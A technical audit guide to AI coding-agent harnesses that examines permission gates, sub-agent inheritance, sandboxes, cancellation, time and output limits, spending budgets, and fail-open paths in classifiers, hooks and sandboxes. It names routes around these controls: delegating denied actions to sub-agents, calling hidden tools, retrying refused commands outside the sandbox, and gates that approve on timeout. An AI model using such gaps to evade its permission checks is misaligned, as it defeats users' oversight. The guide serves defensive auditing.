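### Sub-agents, background runs and extensions

For each kind of sub-agent, the auditor first confirms that its tool calls go through the same gate function as the main loop's. The auditor then finds out which permission rules the sub-agent uses and who answers its approval requests.

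Hermes gives a sub-agent only tools that its parent also has, and then removes six more. In Vibe, a custom sub-agent can't use MCP or plugin tools, and its rules can only add to the session's restrictions. In July, OpenCode's sub-agents inherited the parent's deny rules, but in version 2 a custom sub-agent uses its own permissions, even if they are broader than the parent's. An agent that can't edit files could therefore delegate the edit to a sub-agent that can, unless a rule prevents it from launching that sub-agent. This makes specialised agents easy to configure, but users who restrict the main agent may wrongly assume that the restriction also covers its sub-agents.

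A simple test is to forbid the parent agent from taking an action, start each kind of sub-agent, and have each one request that action. The auditor should repeat the test with a rule added after the sub-agent has started, since the sub-agent may be using an old copy of the rules.

In Claude Code's March source, an ordinary foreground sub-agent could show the user an approval dialog, while a background sub-agent's requests for approval were automatically denied. This is the safe choice when nobody can answer. When Vibe runs from a script, it denies every call that needs approval unless the user has turned on automatic approval. OpenCode leaves the decision to the client program that started the run, so an auditor has to read each client as well as the permission check.

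The harness also needs a reliable way to tell whether a person is present. Joshi recommends recording this for each turn, based on the message that started it. If the harness records it once for the whole conversation, a message from the user in the morning can make a scheduled task that night look supervised. Messages from other agents can also make it look as if a person is present. OpenClaw used to store them with the role `user` and nothing to distinguish them from the user's own words. Its developers fixed this by recording each message's origin separately from its role.

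Extensions can change the permission check itself. Claude Code's deny rules take precedence over hooks, but not always over a type of extension called a mod. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* advises treating an installed mod as part of the permission system. Some extensions also let one tool call others. OpenCode's `execute` tool runs scripts that can call further tools, and according to its documentation, each of these calls is still subject to its own rule. The auditor should confirm this in the code, because a harness that checks only the outer call would let the calls inside it run unchecked.

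### Hiding a tool or refusing the call

A harness can block an action by leaving the tool out of the list it sends to the model, or by refusing the call when it arrives. In the July source, OpenCode left a tool off the list when a rule denied every use of it. Gemini CLI's plan mode sends the model the full list but refuses calls to tools that change anything.

Hiding a tool from the model shortens the prompt and keeps the model from wasting calls on something it can't use. It also gives the model no refusal to work around. This works particularly well for specialised sub-agents. In OpenDev, the harness described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), each sub-agent receives descriptions of only the tools on its own list.

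However, many rules depend on a call's arguments. For example, a harness can't hide `write_file` and still let the model use it to edit files inside the project. Refusing the call also lets the harness give a reason, which the model can pass on to the user or use to choose a safer approach. Joshi recommends that every refusal name the rule or person responsible and state that the action did not happen. A bare "denied" is likely to lead to retries and workarounds, Joshi expects, but whether models retry a refused action in another form remains an open question in Joshi's account.

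Hiding a tool only changes the prompt. The model can still try to call the tool by name, perhaps because the name appears in earlier history or in a file. Suppose the sample harness's developers hide `delete_file` by removing it from the schemas in `build_prompt`. If `run_tool` still finds the function in `TOOLS` and the permission rules allow it, the call succeeds. To fix this, `run_tool` should look up names in the same filtered list that `build_prompt` uses.

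OpenDev's sub-agents all share one tool registry, so an auditor would check whether the registry refuses tools outside a sub-agent's list. A separate approval system runs when a call arrives. Using both is sensible, but only the refusal counts as a gate.

### What a sandbox adds

If the gate misreads a command and approves it, a sandbox can still stop the command from writing outside the project, because the operating system enforces that limit independently of the gate.

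How much a sandbox protects depends on its settings and the harness's permission mode. OpenClaw passed container options such as shared folders to Docker without checking them, so an unsafe option could remove the isolation. Its developers fixed this by validating the options before creating the container. Joshi tested ten other harnesses and recalls that none of those with a most permissive mode kept the sandbox on in that mode.

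A sandbox also has trouble enforcing permissions that depend on an action's purpose. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) considers a research project where the compiler needs to read source files that the agent must not see. A rule about paths can't distinguish the compiler from the agent. A system that tracks processes can, but the compiler inherits the agent's restrictions when the agent starts it. If the user makes an exception for the compiler, the agent can run the compiler and read what it prints. The paper favours enforcement below the level of tools, but doesn't describe a setup that would withstand a hostile agent.

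The auditor should add a column to the call-site table showing whether the sandbox covers each action. If the sample harness had a sandbox for shell commands, the entry would be "yes" only for `run_command`. The other six call sites run inside the harness's own process, so the sandbox would not stop the two that have no gate, the clean-up deletion and the scheduled email.

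## Checking cancellation, time limits and output limits

After an action passes its permission check, the harness still has to control it while it runs. It should stop the action if the user cancels it or it takes too long, and limit how much of its output reaches the model. The harness often keeps working when this code fails, so a tester who looks only for crashes will miss the failure.

Bug reports from related software show a similar pattern. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) classified 5,669 bug reports about five libraries for building agents, including LangChain and AutoGen. Incorrect functionality, one of seven symptom categories, was the main symptom in 76% of the reports. About 92% of the failures appeared while the agent was carrying out its task. These libraries are not harnesses, and the figures include only reported failures. Users may never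 notice a process that keeps running after they cancel it, so bug reports probably understate such defects.

### Stopping the wait and stopping the work

Suppose the sample harness's developers let the user press Esc to cancel a turn. The key handler sets `session.cancelled`, and `run_turn` calls this function in place of `run_tool`:

```python
def run_until_cancelled(call, session):
    future = POOL.submit(run_tool, call)    # runs in another thread
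    while not future.done():
        if session.cancelled.is_set():
            raise TurnCancelled()
        time.sleep(0.1)
    return future.result()
```

When the user presses Esc, the function raises an error, the turn ends and the terminal shows "Cancelled". However, the tool keeps running in the other thread because the harness has only stopped waiting for it.

In the timeline below, the model has requested two tool calls in one response. The first runs a test script, which starts a test server, runs the tests for 12 seconds and then writes `results.txt`. The second posts the outcome to the issue tracker.

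| Time | As written | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Harness starts the script | Harness starts the script in its own process group |
| 4.0 s | User presses Esc | User presses Esc |
| 4.1 s | Terminal shows "Cancelled"; tests continue | Terminal shows "Stopping"; harness sends SIGTERM to the group |
| 4.3 s | Tests continue | Script and tests exit, but the server ignores the signal |
| 9.1 s | Tests continue | Harness sends SIGKILL, which ends the server |
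| 9.2 s | Tests continue | Harness saves a result for both calls; terminal shows "Cancelled" |
| 10.0 s | User edits `results.txt` | User edits `results.txt` |
| 12.0 s | Script overwrites the user's edit; server keeps running | Nothing happens |
| 30.0 s | User sends a message; model provider rejects the prompt because two tool calls have no results | User sends a message; provider accepts the prompt |

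SIGTERM is a request for a process to exit, and SIGKILL ends the process immediately. A process group lets the harness signal a command and its child processes together. Without one, the harness may kill only the shell while the programs that the shell started keep running. Python's `subprocess.run` can leave those programs running when its time limit expires.

According to Bui, OpenDev stops background commands the same way as the repaired sample harness, waiting five seconds between SIGTERM and SIGKILL. The auditor should check how such code decides whether to send SIGKILL. If it checks only whether the first process has exited, a child that ignored SIGTERM can survive. A program can also leave its process group, and the harness then needs a container or another operating-system mechanism to find it. Windows needs separate code for stopping processes.

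When the user presses Ctrl+C, the terminal sends the signal only to the foreground process group, so the harness has to pass it on to any command running in its own group. If the harness crashes, it can't pass on the signal, and the command is orphaned. The auditor can test for orphaned processes by killing the harness during a long command and listing the processes that remain.

The sample harness's `clean_up` routine deletes temporary files after a cancellation. It should wait until every process in the group has exited before deleting them, because the script could still be using the files or could create them again after `clean_up` has finished.

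### Following the stop signal

The auditor starts at the code that handles the cancel key press and follows the cancellation signal to every running operation. JavaScript and TypeScript harnesses often use an `AbortController` for this. Calling its `abort` method only marks its signal as aborted. An operation stops only if its code received that signal and reacts to it, so the auditor should list the functions that accept a signal and look for calls that leave it out.

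A key press meant to interrupt the agent may not reach it. In OpenDev, open dialogs take priority over interrupts to the agent, which prevents a dialog from staying on screen after its turn has ended. However, a user who presses the key once may close the dialog without stopping the agent. The auditor should check that closing an approval dialog counts as a refusal, and check whether other tools keep running in the meantime.

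OpenDev checks for an interrupt at six points in each pass through its loop, including before the main model call and during tool execution. With this design, the auditor has to find out how long the code can run between checks. A model request that takes a minute could delay the stop by a minute, unless the interrupt also closes the connection. If the connection closes partway through a response, the harness should discard any tool calls it has parsed from that response.

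The audit should also cover calls waiting in a queue. *Composable Building Blocks for Resilient Asynchronous Code* (2026) describes JavaScript functions that add queues, retries and time limits to other functions. If the caller cancels a queued call, the queue drops it without running it. A harness without this step can start a tool after the user has cancelled the turn.

Retry code can undo a cancellation if it treats the cancellation as a failure. The same library recognises cancellations by the error name `AbortError` and doesn't retry them, replace them with a fallback or cache them. It may retry a timeout like any other failure, so a slow tool call that had succeeded could run twice. The auditor should check every block that catches errors around a model or tool call. In the sample harness, if a tool raised `TurnCancelled` itself, the `except Exception` line in `run_tool` would turn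 it into an error message for the model, and the loop would continue. Catching `TurnCancelled` first and raising it again would fix this.

Sub-agents often have their own stop signals. In Claude Code's March source, Barbaste and colleagues found that each sub-agent receives an isolated `AbortController`. This lets the harness stop one sub-agent without stopping the others, but the harness must also pass the user's cancellation to all of them. An auditor would look for code that aborts the child's controller when the parent's signal aborts. That code must also check whether the parent has already aborted, because a listener added after the abort never runs.

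In OpenDev, the main agent passes a sub-agent three services, a mode manager, an approval manager and an undo manager. None of these is the interrupt token, so the auditor has to find another route by which an interrupt reaches the sub-agent's loop. Some sub-agents also run in the background on purpose. If they are meant to keep running after the turn ends, the user needs a way to see and stop them.

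A cancellation can also stop prompts that arrive after it. The change *fix(server): prevent cancels from affecting future prompts* fixed this bug in Crush, an open-source coding agent. The repaired code numbers each prompt as it arrives. A cancellation applies only to the prompts numbered so far, and later prompts run normally.

### Cancelling remote work

A harness can only request that someone else's server stop a process, and how it does this depends on the connection. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a client connected through standard input and output must send a `notifications/cancelled` message with the request's ID. A client connected over HTTP closes the response stream, which the server must treat as a cancellation. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025), a party cancels by sending the notification, so a harness that supports both versions may need both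 methods.

The server should then stop processing, free its resources and send no response. These are recommendations, and the server may ignore the notification if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished, or can't cancel the work. The client should ignore any response that arrives late. A harness can therefore follow the protocol exactly without any guarantee that the remote action stopped.

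An HTTP disconnection counts as a cancellation, so a network failure can interrupt a request that the user wanted to finish. If the harness then retries automatically, it may repeat an action that the server completed just before the connection failed.

Long-running tools may use the Model Context Protocol's tasks extension, where the server returns a task ID and the client asks for the result later. According to the protocol's *Tasks*, the client must cancel these tasks with `tasks/cancel` and must not use the ordinary cancellation notification. The server has to acknowledge the request but doesn't have to stop the work, and the task may still finish successfully. The Model Context Protocol explains that its C# library gives each tool a cancellation token and triggers it when the client sends `tasks/cancel`, but this helps only if the tool's code checks the token.

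The extension lets a client delete everything it has stored about a task as soon as it sends the cancellation. This is a poor choice for a tool that changes something, because the harness can no longer check whether the change happened. It is better to keep the task ID, check the status until the task ends, and record the outcome. Until the outcome is known, the interface should show that the user has requested cancellation, not that the work has stopped.

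### What must hold after a cancellation

The first requirement is that nothing the harness controls causes side effects after the documented time for cancellation has passed. A simple test is to run a command whose child process adds a line to a file every second, cancel the turn, and check that the file stops growing within that time. The test is worth repeating with a sub-agent, a queued tool call and an MCP server running on the auditor's own machine.

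Stopping an action does not reverse it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* warns that pressing Esc doesn't undo completed file changes or external actions. It adds that Claude Code then sends any message the user had queued, so new work may begin right after the stop. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agent SDK has an optional feature that restores earlier copies of files. An auditor should check which changes such a feature records, since restoring a file doesn't undo an email or a database update.

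Every tool call in the history needs a result, even if the tool never ran. OpenDev checks the message list before each model call and inserts an error message for any tool call without a result. A message such as "Cancelled before it started" is accurate for a queued call, but a call that was already running may have taken effect. If the harness records that call as never started, the model may repeat it in the next turn, for example by sending the same email again. "Cancelled while running; outcome unknown" gives the model a reason to check whether the call took effect before retrying it.

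Finally, no approval request from the cancelled turn should remain open. Under *Prompt Turn* in the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting code editors to agents, the editor must answer every pending permission request with `cancelled`. The agent should stop its model requests and tools as soon as possible, and must report that the turn has been cancelled only after they have stopped. The protocol's *Cancellation* includes an example in which the agent cancels both a terminal command and a permission request before it ends the turn. In version 2 of the protocol, agents should also ignore answers that arrive after the cancellation.

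In OpenDev's web interface, an approval request can stay open for 300 seconds, so a user can cancel the turn and then click "approve" in the browser. An auditor should test this late approval. In the sample harness, each approval request could include the ID of its turn, and `check_permission` would accept an answer only while that turn is active. The code should hold a lock while it checks the turn and starts the action, so that a cancellation can't occur between the two.

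### Time limits

For every operation that can block, the auditor should find the time limit, where the clock starts, and what the code does when time runs out. These operations include model requests, shell commands, MCP calls, hooks and sub-agents. Gates need time limits too, and a gate that times out may fail open. When any other operation times out, the harness has to stop it the same way it would if the user had cancelled, so a bug in the cancellation code is likely to affect timeouts as well.

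OpenDev's first version used one fixed time limit for shell commands, which killed every development server. It now uses an idle limit of 60 seconds, which restarts whenever the command produces output, and an absolute limit of 600 seconds. The idle limit catches a stuck command quickly, but it also kills a slow compiler that prints nothing. The absolute limit is necessary because a faulty command can keep printing indefinitely.

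The Model Context Protocol recommends the same arrangement. A client may reset its timeout when the server reports progress, but it should always enforce a maximum total time. Without that limit, a malicious or broken server can hold a call open by continually reporting progress.

OpenDev moves a command to the background if its text matches one of 16 patterns for development servers. The auditor should check whether the two time limits still apply to background commands, and whether the process stops when the session ends. An overly broad pattern could exempt an ordinary command from both limits.

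### Output limits

A harness can limit output while reading it, after reading it but before saving it to the history, or only when building the prompt. The choice affects memory use and the evidence that remains after an incident, even though the model may receive the same text in all three cases.

Suppose a test command prints 10 MB of plain English text (10 million characters) and the harness caps output at 30,000 characters. At about four characters per token, the full output would add roughly 2.5 million tokens to every later model call. The capped version adds about 7,500 tokens and contains 0.3% of the output.

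| Where the cap applies | Peak memory for the output | Saved in the history | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| While reading | Under 1 MB | 30,000 characters | 99.7% of the output, for the model and the log |
| After reading, before saving | About 20 MB | 30,000 characters | 99.7% of the output, for the model and the log |
| When building the prompt | About 20 MB | 10 million characters | 99.7% of the output, for the model only |

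The 20 MB estimate assumes Python briefly holds both the original bytes and the decoded text. A single emoji in the output can raise memory use to about 50 MB, because Python then uses four bytes for every character in the string. Most computers can handle that, but a command that prints 10 GB may crash the harness before either of the later caps takes effect.

The sample harness shortens output with `output[:MAX_OUTPUT]` after the tool has returned, so it has the second design. Only a cap applied during reading protects the harness's memory. If the harness stops reading at the cap, the command blocks once the operating system's buffer is full and hangs until a time limit ends it. The harness should keep reading and either discard the excess or write it to a file with its own size limit.

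The sample harness also keeps only the beginning of the output. Test programs usually print their failures and totals at the end, so the model might see 30,000 characters of passing tests and report success. This version keeps both ends and marks the gap:

```python
def shorten(output, limit=30_000):
    if len(output) <= limit:
        return output
    half = (limit - 100) // 2               # leaves room for the marker
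    omitted = len(output) - 2 * half
    return (output[:half]
            + f"\n[{omitted:,} characters omitted]\n"
            + output[-half:])
```

For the 10 MB result, the marker reads "9,970,100 characters omitted". The command's exit code should be in a separate field, so that shortening the text can't remove it.

Without a truncation marker, the model can mistake part of a file for the whole. If it then rewrites the file from what it has seen, it deletes the rest. A read-before-write check may not prevent this, because the agent did read the file and the file has not changed since. The log should also record the original and shortened lengths, so that an investigator can tell what the model saw. These lengths should have their own fields, because a file can contain text that looks like the harness's marker.

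Real harnesses often have several limits that interact. OpenDev's include:

| Where | Limit |
|---|---|
| `read_file` | 2,000 lines by default; above 30,000 characters, only the first and last 10,000 remain |
| `run_command` | 30,000 characters, taken from the beginning and end |
| `search` | 50 matches and 30,000 characters |
| `fetch_url` | 50,000 characters |
| Any result above 8,000 characters | A file stores the output; the model receives a 500-character preview and the file's path |

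A file of 30,001 characters therefore yields less text than a file of 30,000, because the harness removes about a third of the longer file. The search limit can also cause mistakes. If a function has 80 uses and the search returns 50 without marking the result as incomplete, the agent may rename those 50 and leave the other 30 broken.

The auditor should test the order of the last two steps in OpenDev. The preview refers the model to a file that is meant to hold the full output, but the file will be incomplete if `run_command` removes the middle of the output before the harness writes the file. To check, the auditor can run a command that prints 50,000 characters of numbered lines and look for missing numbers in the file. Background commands write their output to files as they run, so the auditor should also check whether anything stops those files from filling the disk. The saved files may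 contain passwords or private data, so the auditor should note who can read them and when the harness deletes them.

### Limits on steps and spending

An agent can also waste time and money by taking many short, successful actions in a row. Harnesses differ widely in how they limit this. The figures below come from the July 2026 source code that Barbaste and colleagues read.

| Harness | Limit | What to check |
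|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 100 turns per session by default | What the code counts as a turn |
| Hermes | 90 iterations, plus one final call for a summary | Running code through `execute_code` doesn't use up iterations |
| Mistral Vibe | Optional checks on turns, price and tokens before each turn | Which checks the chosen configuration turns on |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Steps and cost, checked before each model call; total running time | Whether retries inside `model.query` count |
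| OpenCode | No step limit by default | At a configured limit, it adds a message that tools are disabled |
| Pi | None | Whether an extension or outside program adds one |

In OpenCode, the auditor should check whether the harness also refuses tool calls after it adds the message, since the model could ignore it. Many harnesses look for repeated actions. Gemini CLI ends the loop after five identical tool calls. Hermes has a hard stop after eight identical failures, but it is off by default, so users normally get only warnings in the tool results. OpenCode asks the user after three identical calls, which helps little in an unattended run that approves every request automatically.

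Bui gives two accounts of what OpenDev does when the model makes the same call three times within its last 20 calls. In the text, the harness first adds a warning and skips the call, and asks the user only if the call recurs. In the printed algorithm, it asks the user immediately. An auditor would have to read the code to find out which is correct. Either version can miss a loop in which the model changes one character of the arguments each time.

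Spending limits are harder to enforce because the exact cost of a model call is known only after the call finishes. Suppose the limit is $5 and the agent has spent $4.90. Eight sub-agents check the total at the same moment, and because it is below the limit, each makes a call that costs 50 cents. The total becomes $8.90. To prevent this, the harness can reserve the highest possible cost of each call from a shared budget before sending it, then return the unused amount.

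Retries and sub-agents should therefore draw on the same budget as the main loop. OpenDev gives each sub-agent its own iteration budget, which stops any one from running forever but doesn't limit their total. If a main loop can make 50 model calls, and each response can start five sub-agents with 50 calls of their own, one user message can lead to 12,550 model calls. In Anthropic's SDK, the model can write a script that starts up to 1,000 sub-agents, with 16 running at once. The auditor should work out this worst case from the code and compare it with the limit users see in the settings.

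### What the bounded-loops paper proves

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves a limit of this kind for a particular design. Each step of a task has a worker, a fixed number of attempts, and a separate check that decides whether the work is finished. The worker can't modify the check. The steps form a graph, and if a later step fails, the harness may send work back to an earlier, finished step. This is called a repair, and it restores the steps' used-up attempts.

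Repairs make it difficult to prove that the process ends. If each step had its own repair budget, two steps could keep sending work back to each other forever. The proof therefore requires a single repair budget for the whole graph, the most important of its three conditions. Every attempt reduces the number of attempts left. A repair can raise that number, but it uses up one of the remaining repairs, and nothing restores those, so the process must end.

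The maximum number of attempts is (R + 1) times the sum of the steps' attempt limits, where R is the number of repairs allowed. For example, if one step has four attempts, another has three, and the graph allows two repairs, the maximum is 3 × 7 = 21 attempts. An operator can calculate this before starting the run, but it limits the running time only if each attempt also has a time limit.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also prove that the harness never marks a task as done unless the check for every step has recorded a verdict, but they don't prove that the verdicts are right. In their own published catalogue, they found 47 faulty checks, including some that would pass if the worker deleted the file it was supposed to produce. After repairs, the checks wrongly accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged results, but they wrongly accepted 23.3% of results with new kinds of damage. The first result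 mainly showed that the repairs had dealt with the kinds of damage already in the test.

The system also enforces a spending limit during each attempt and reserves part of the budget so the agent can write a handover note before it stops. This is a better design than checking only between attempts, but the evidence that it works comes from testing, because the paper's formal proofs cover only termination and the recorded verdicts.

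The most useful finding for an auditor may be that the researchers six times found a limit in their own work that they had declared but that no code enforced. One of these was an assumption in their mathematics. For each limit in a harness's settings, the auditor should find the code that reads the value, the code that compares it with the current total, and the code that stops the work. A test with the limit set to one step or one cent quickly shows whether all three are connected.

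## Finding fail-open paths

Even when every path to an action goes through a gate, the gate can fail to return a decision. Its service may be down, its settings file may be missing, or it may need input from a user who is away. The calling code then determines whether the tool runs. Developers often write that code just to keep the program running after an error, without noticing that they are also making a permission decision.

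### The search

The auditor takes each gate from the call-site list, writes down the ways it could fail to answer, and reads what the caller does in each case. The gate itself may be faultless. For example, it may correctly raise an error when it can't reach its classifier, only for the calling function to catch the error and run the tool. (A call site with no gate at all is a different defect, which the call-site audit finds.)

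| How the gate fails | What to read |
|---|---|
| It raises an exception | The handler that catches it, and the value of the decision variable afterwards |
| It takes too long | The code that runs when the time limit expires |
| Its reply is malformed | The parser, and the branch for a value that is neither "allow" nor "deny" |
| Its configuration is missing | The value the code uses when a file or field is absent or unreadable |
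| A program it needs is absent | The code that handles a process that can't start |
| It doesn't support the platform | The test for the operating system, and the branch for all other systems |
| No user is present | The value the approval function returns without a terminal |

Four code patterns are worth searching for near each gate. In Python they look like this:

```python
try:                                        # broad exception handler
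    check_permission(name, args, origin)
except Exception:
    pass

decision = reply.get("decision", "allow")   # permissive default

if classifier is not None:                  # optional check
    classifier.review(name, args)

log.warning("Sandbox unavailable")          # warning, then execution
run_command(args["command"])
```

Most of the repairs are short. The handler should refuse the action, a missing field should count as "deny", and the code that logs the warning should return an error instead of running the command. The optional check needs more thought because `classifier` can be `None` for two reasons. Skipping the check is correct if the user never configured a classifier, but the harness should refuse the action if a configured classifier failed to load, so the code has to record these cases differently.

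The same patterns can be shorter and easier to miss in other languages. In TypeScript, `classifier?.review(call)` skips the review when there is no classifier. In Rust, `unwrap_or_default()` replaces a failed result with the default value of the expected type, so the auditor has to find out whether that default means "allow". A shell script normally returns the exit code of its last command, so it can report success after a check has refused, if the script ends with a successful log upload.

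A gate that never starts may not produce an error. In an example from Anthropic, a Claude Code hook meant for every tool of an MCP server called `memory` needs the pattern `mcp__memory__.*`. With the pattern `mcp__memory`, Claude Code looks for a tool of exactly that name, finds none, and never runs the hook. Claude Code also limits each source of skills to 1,024 hooks per session. A skill that exceeds the limit runs without any of its hooks, and the explanation appears only in the debug log. The auditor should therefore confirm that each gate registers and runs, as well as read its error handling.

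### A decision table for three gates

In the sample harness's strict profile, every shell command needs approval from three gates: the written rules, a classifier and the user. An earlier "always allow" counts as the user's approval. Each gate raises `TimeoutError` when its own time limit expires, and this code combines their answers:

```python
GATES = (rule_gate, classifier_gate, user_gate)

def ask_gate(gate, name, args, origin):
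    decision = "allow"
    try:
        decision = gate(name, args, origin)
    except Exception as error:              # includes TimeoutError
        log.warning("%s gave no answer: %s", gate.__name__, error)
    return decision

def check_permission(name, args, origin):
    for gate in GATES:
        if ask_gate(gate, name, args, origin) == "deny":
            raise PermissionError(f"{gate.__name__} refused {name}")
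```

The auditor fills in a decision table from the code. "Continue" means the harness moves on to the next gate or, after the last one, runs the command.

| Gate | Allow | Deny | Error | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rule_gate` | Continue | Refuse | Continue, e.g. when the rule file doesn't parse | Continue, e.g. when a pattern takes too long to match |
| `classifier_gate` | Continue | Refuse | Continue, e.g. when the service rejects the request | Continue, e.g. when no reply arrives in ten seconds |
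| `user_gate` | Continue | Refuse | Continue, e.g. when there is no terminal | Continue, e.g. when the user is away |

Every entry in the last two columns should be "Refuse". Suppose the user has clicked "always allow" for the project's test command, so `rule_gate` and `user_gate` both allow it by name. Only the classifier examines the test files, which the agent has just edited. If the classifier takes too long, `ask_gate` logs a warning and returns "allow", and the edited tests run without review.

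Three gates with four possible outcomes each give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. The command should run in only one of them, where all three gates allow it. With this code it runs in 27, including the combination where all three gates time out. The cause is a single wrong default, `decision = "allow"`.

The same line can turn a cancellation into an approval. If the user presses Esc at the approval question, `user_gate` raises `TurnCancelled`. The broad handler catches it, and `ask_gate` returns "allow".

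Changing the default to "deny" would fix all of these cases but leave a defect in `check_permission`, which looks for a refusal when it should look for an approval. A gate that returned `None`, or "DENY" in capitals, would still let the command run. The repaired version accepts only an exact "allow":

```python
def ask_gate(gate, name, args, origin):
    try:
        decision = gate(name, args, origin)
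    except TurnCancelled:
        raise
    except Exception as error:
        log.error("%s gave no answer: %s", gate.__name__, error)
        return "unavailable"
    return decision if decision in ("allow", "deny") else "unavailable"
```

def check_permission(name, args, origin):
    for gate in GATES:
        decision = ask_gate(gate, name, args, origin)
        if decision != "allow":
            raise PermissionError(
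                f"{name} did not run ({gate.__name__}: {decision})")
```

The code keeps "unavailable" separate from "deny" because the model and the user should respond to them differently. After a denial, the model should look for a safer approach, but after an outage it may make sense to retry the same call later.

### How many calls run unchecked

Suppose the sample harness makes 2,000 tool calls a day and its classifier times out on 0.5% of them. If the classifier fails open, 2,000 × 0.005 = 10 calls a day run unchecked, or 3,650 a year. If all three gates fail open independently at that rate, about 30 calls a day miss at least one check.

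Most of these calls would be harmless. OpenAI reports that Auto-review, a model that reviews risky actions in Codex, approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. If the sample harness's classifier also refused 1%, then about once every ten days it would miss a call it would have refused.

However, failures cluster, which an average doesn't show. If the 2,000 calls are spread over an eight-hour day, a one-hour outage leaves 250 calls unchecked, as many as in 25 ordinary days. Failures may also be more likely when the risk is higher. *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong* (Vaughan, 2026) lists reasons why the Codex reviewer may finish without a verdict, including a network interruption, a truncated reply, and a transcript too long for the reviewer's context window. Long sessions tend to contain a lot of text from files and web pages, so a reviewer that fails on long transcripts is likely to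 fail when the transcript contains the most untrusted text.

A retry with the same overlong transcript will probably fail again. One retry would reduce the unchecked calls from ten a day to one every 20 days only if timeouts were independent. It is better to shorten what the reviewer receives. Since version 0.119.0, Codex has sent its reviewer only the changes to the transcript.

### Three designs that fail closed

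Codex's reviewer is a sub-agent that decides, in place of the user, whether to allow requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. OpenAI's *Add guardian approval MVP*, the change that introduced it, specifies that Codex refuses the action if the reviewer times out, fails to start, returns malformed output or has any other error. Including "any other error" is the most valuable part of the rule because it covers failures nobody anticipated. In the July source code that Barbaste and colleagues read, Codex still refuses the action on timeouts and malformed output.

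According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex responds to a denial by instructing the main agent not to pursue the same outcome by another route. It reports a timeout separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. Codex aborts the turn after three consecutive denials, or after ten denials in the last 50 reviews. Any review that doesn't end in a denial resets the count of consecutive denials, so an auditor should check whether a timeout resets it too. The reviewer receives only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, so it doesn't protect against harmful actions that the sandbox already permits.

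OpenHands rates the risk of each action with several analysers and uses the highest rating. If an analyser breaks, its rating becomes HIGH. One analyser uses the agent's own estimate of the risk, which would be a poor gate by itself, but here it can raise the final rating and never lower it.

A HIGH rating doesn't stop an action unless other code acts on it. In OpenHands, a separate confirmation policy determines whether to ask the user. If the analyser breaks, `ConfirmRisky` should require confirmation, but under `NeverConfirm` the action presumably runs anyway. The auditor should also check where the UNKNOWN rating ranks and whether `ConfirmRisky` requires confirmation for it. One analyser relies on an outside service, so an outage could make every action HIGH and trigger a confirmation request each time.

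Hermes blocks commands that match any of twelve fixed patterns for catastrophic actions, such as formatting a disk, even when all approval is turned off. It reads the setting that turns approval off only at start-up. The check runs inside the harness without a network service or a model, so it has few ways to fail other than not recognising a command.

The auditor should also check the rest of Hermes's approval system for fail-open paths. The system can ask a second model to answer APPROVE, DENY or ESCALATE, so the auditor should find out what happens if the model replies with anything else or doesn't reply. Hermes also uses an external program to scan content, and the auditor should check what Hermes does when that program isn't installed.

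### When a hook crashes

In Claude Code, a hook can block a tool call by exiting with code 2 or by returning a refusal in JSON. By default, the call goes ahead if the hook crashes, times out, prints invalid JSON or can't start because its script is missing. Code 1, which most programs use to report failure, normally doesn't block the call either. From version 2.1.295, `onFailure: "block"` reverses this behaviour for hooks that run a command or contact a web address. Anthropic describes several exceptions:

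- A callback hook in the Agent SDK blocks the tool call when it times out.
- A hook that calls an MCP tool lets the action proceed if the server isn't connected.
- On Windows without Git Bash, some hooks block the call when they fail, even without the `onFailure` setting. If the user later installs Git for Windows, the same hooks start to fail open.

The finding "Claude Code hooks fail open" is therefore too broad. The evidence record needs to include the hook type and event, as well as the version and platform.

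Codex uses the same exit codes. According to Vaughan (2026), if a hook exits with any code other than 0 or 2, Codex shows an error but doesn't block the call. According to OpenAI's Codex hooks documentation, if a pre-tool-call hook returns a field Codex doesn't support for that type of hook, Codex marks the hook as failed, reports the error and continues the call. OpenAI wrote in an earlier version of the documentation that such fields "fail open".

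One of the unsupported values is "ask", which Claude Code supports. Most of Codex's hook vocabulary comes from Claude Code, so a team may well reuse a Claude Code hook in Codex. A hook that prompts the user about a risky command in Claude Code would let the command continue in Codex, subject only to the sandbox and the other checks.

Codex also skips any new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it. It recognizes trusted hooks by a stored hash of their definitions. This review protects the user from malicious hooks, but editing the definition of a guard hook turns the guard off until someone reviews the change. Codex prints a warning at start-up, but nobody may read it in an unattended run. Administrators can avoid the problem by delivering the hook through managed settings, which Codex trusts automatically.

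The author of a Codex hook can make most crashes block the call by wrapping the check in a short script:

```sh
#!/bin/sh
timeout 8 python3 /opt/guards/check.py || {
    echo "The policy check refused this call or failed." >&2
    exit 2
}
```

The script's time limit must be shorter than the harness's limit for the hook, which is 600 seconds by default in Codex. The wrapper doesn't help if Codex skips the hook, the wrapper is missing, or the check exits normally after printing something Codex doesn't support.

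OpenHands also follows Claude Code's exit codes, so it fails open when a hook crashes. When an analyser crashes, however, it rates the action HIGH. An auditor who has examined one gate in a harness can't assume the others fail the same way.

### When the sandbox cannot start

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If the user turns it on but it can't start, because a program is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code runs commands without it. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code shows a warning first. The pattern to search for is a warning after which the commands still run. If `failIfUnavailable` is set to true, Claude Code exits at start-up instead.

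That setting applies only when the sandbox can't start. When a command fails inside a working sandbox, the model may try to run it again outside. Anthropic warns that an existing allow rule for the command also approves the retry, so the user may see no prompt. To keep every command inside the sandbox, an administrator must also set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false and review the list of excluded commands.

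Ubuntu 24.04 and later are a good test case because their default security policy prevents Bubblewrap, which Claude Code uses on Linux, from creating the isolated environment it needs. Bubblewrap can therefore be installed but not work, so an auditor should check that `failIfUnavailable` detects this failure as well as a missing program.

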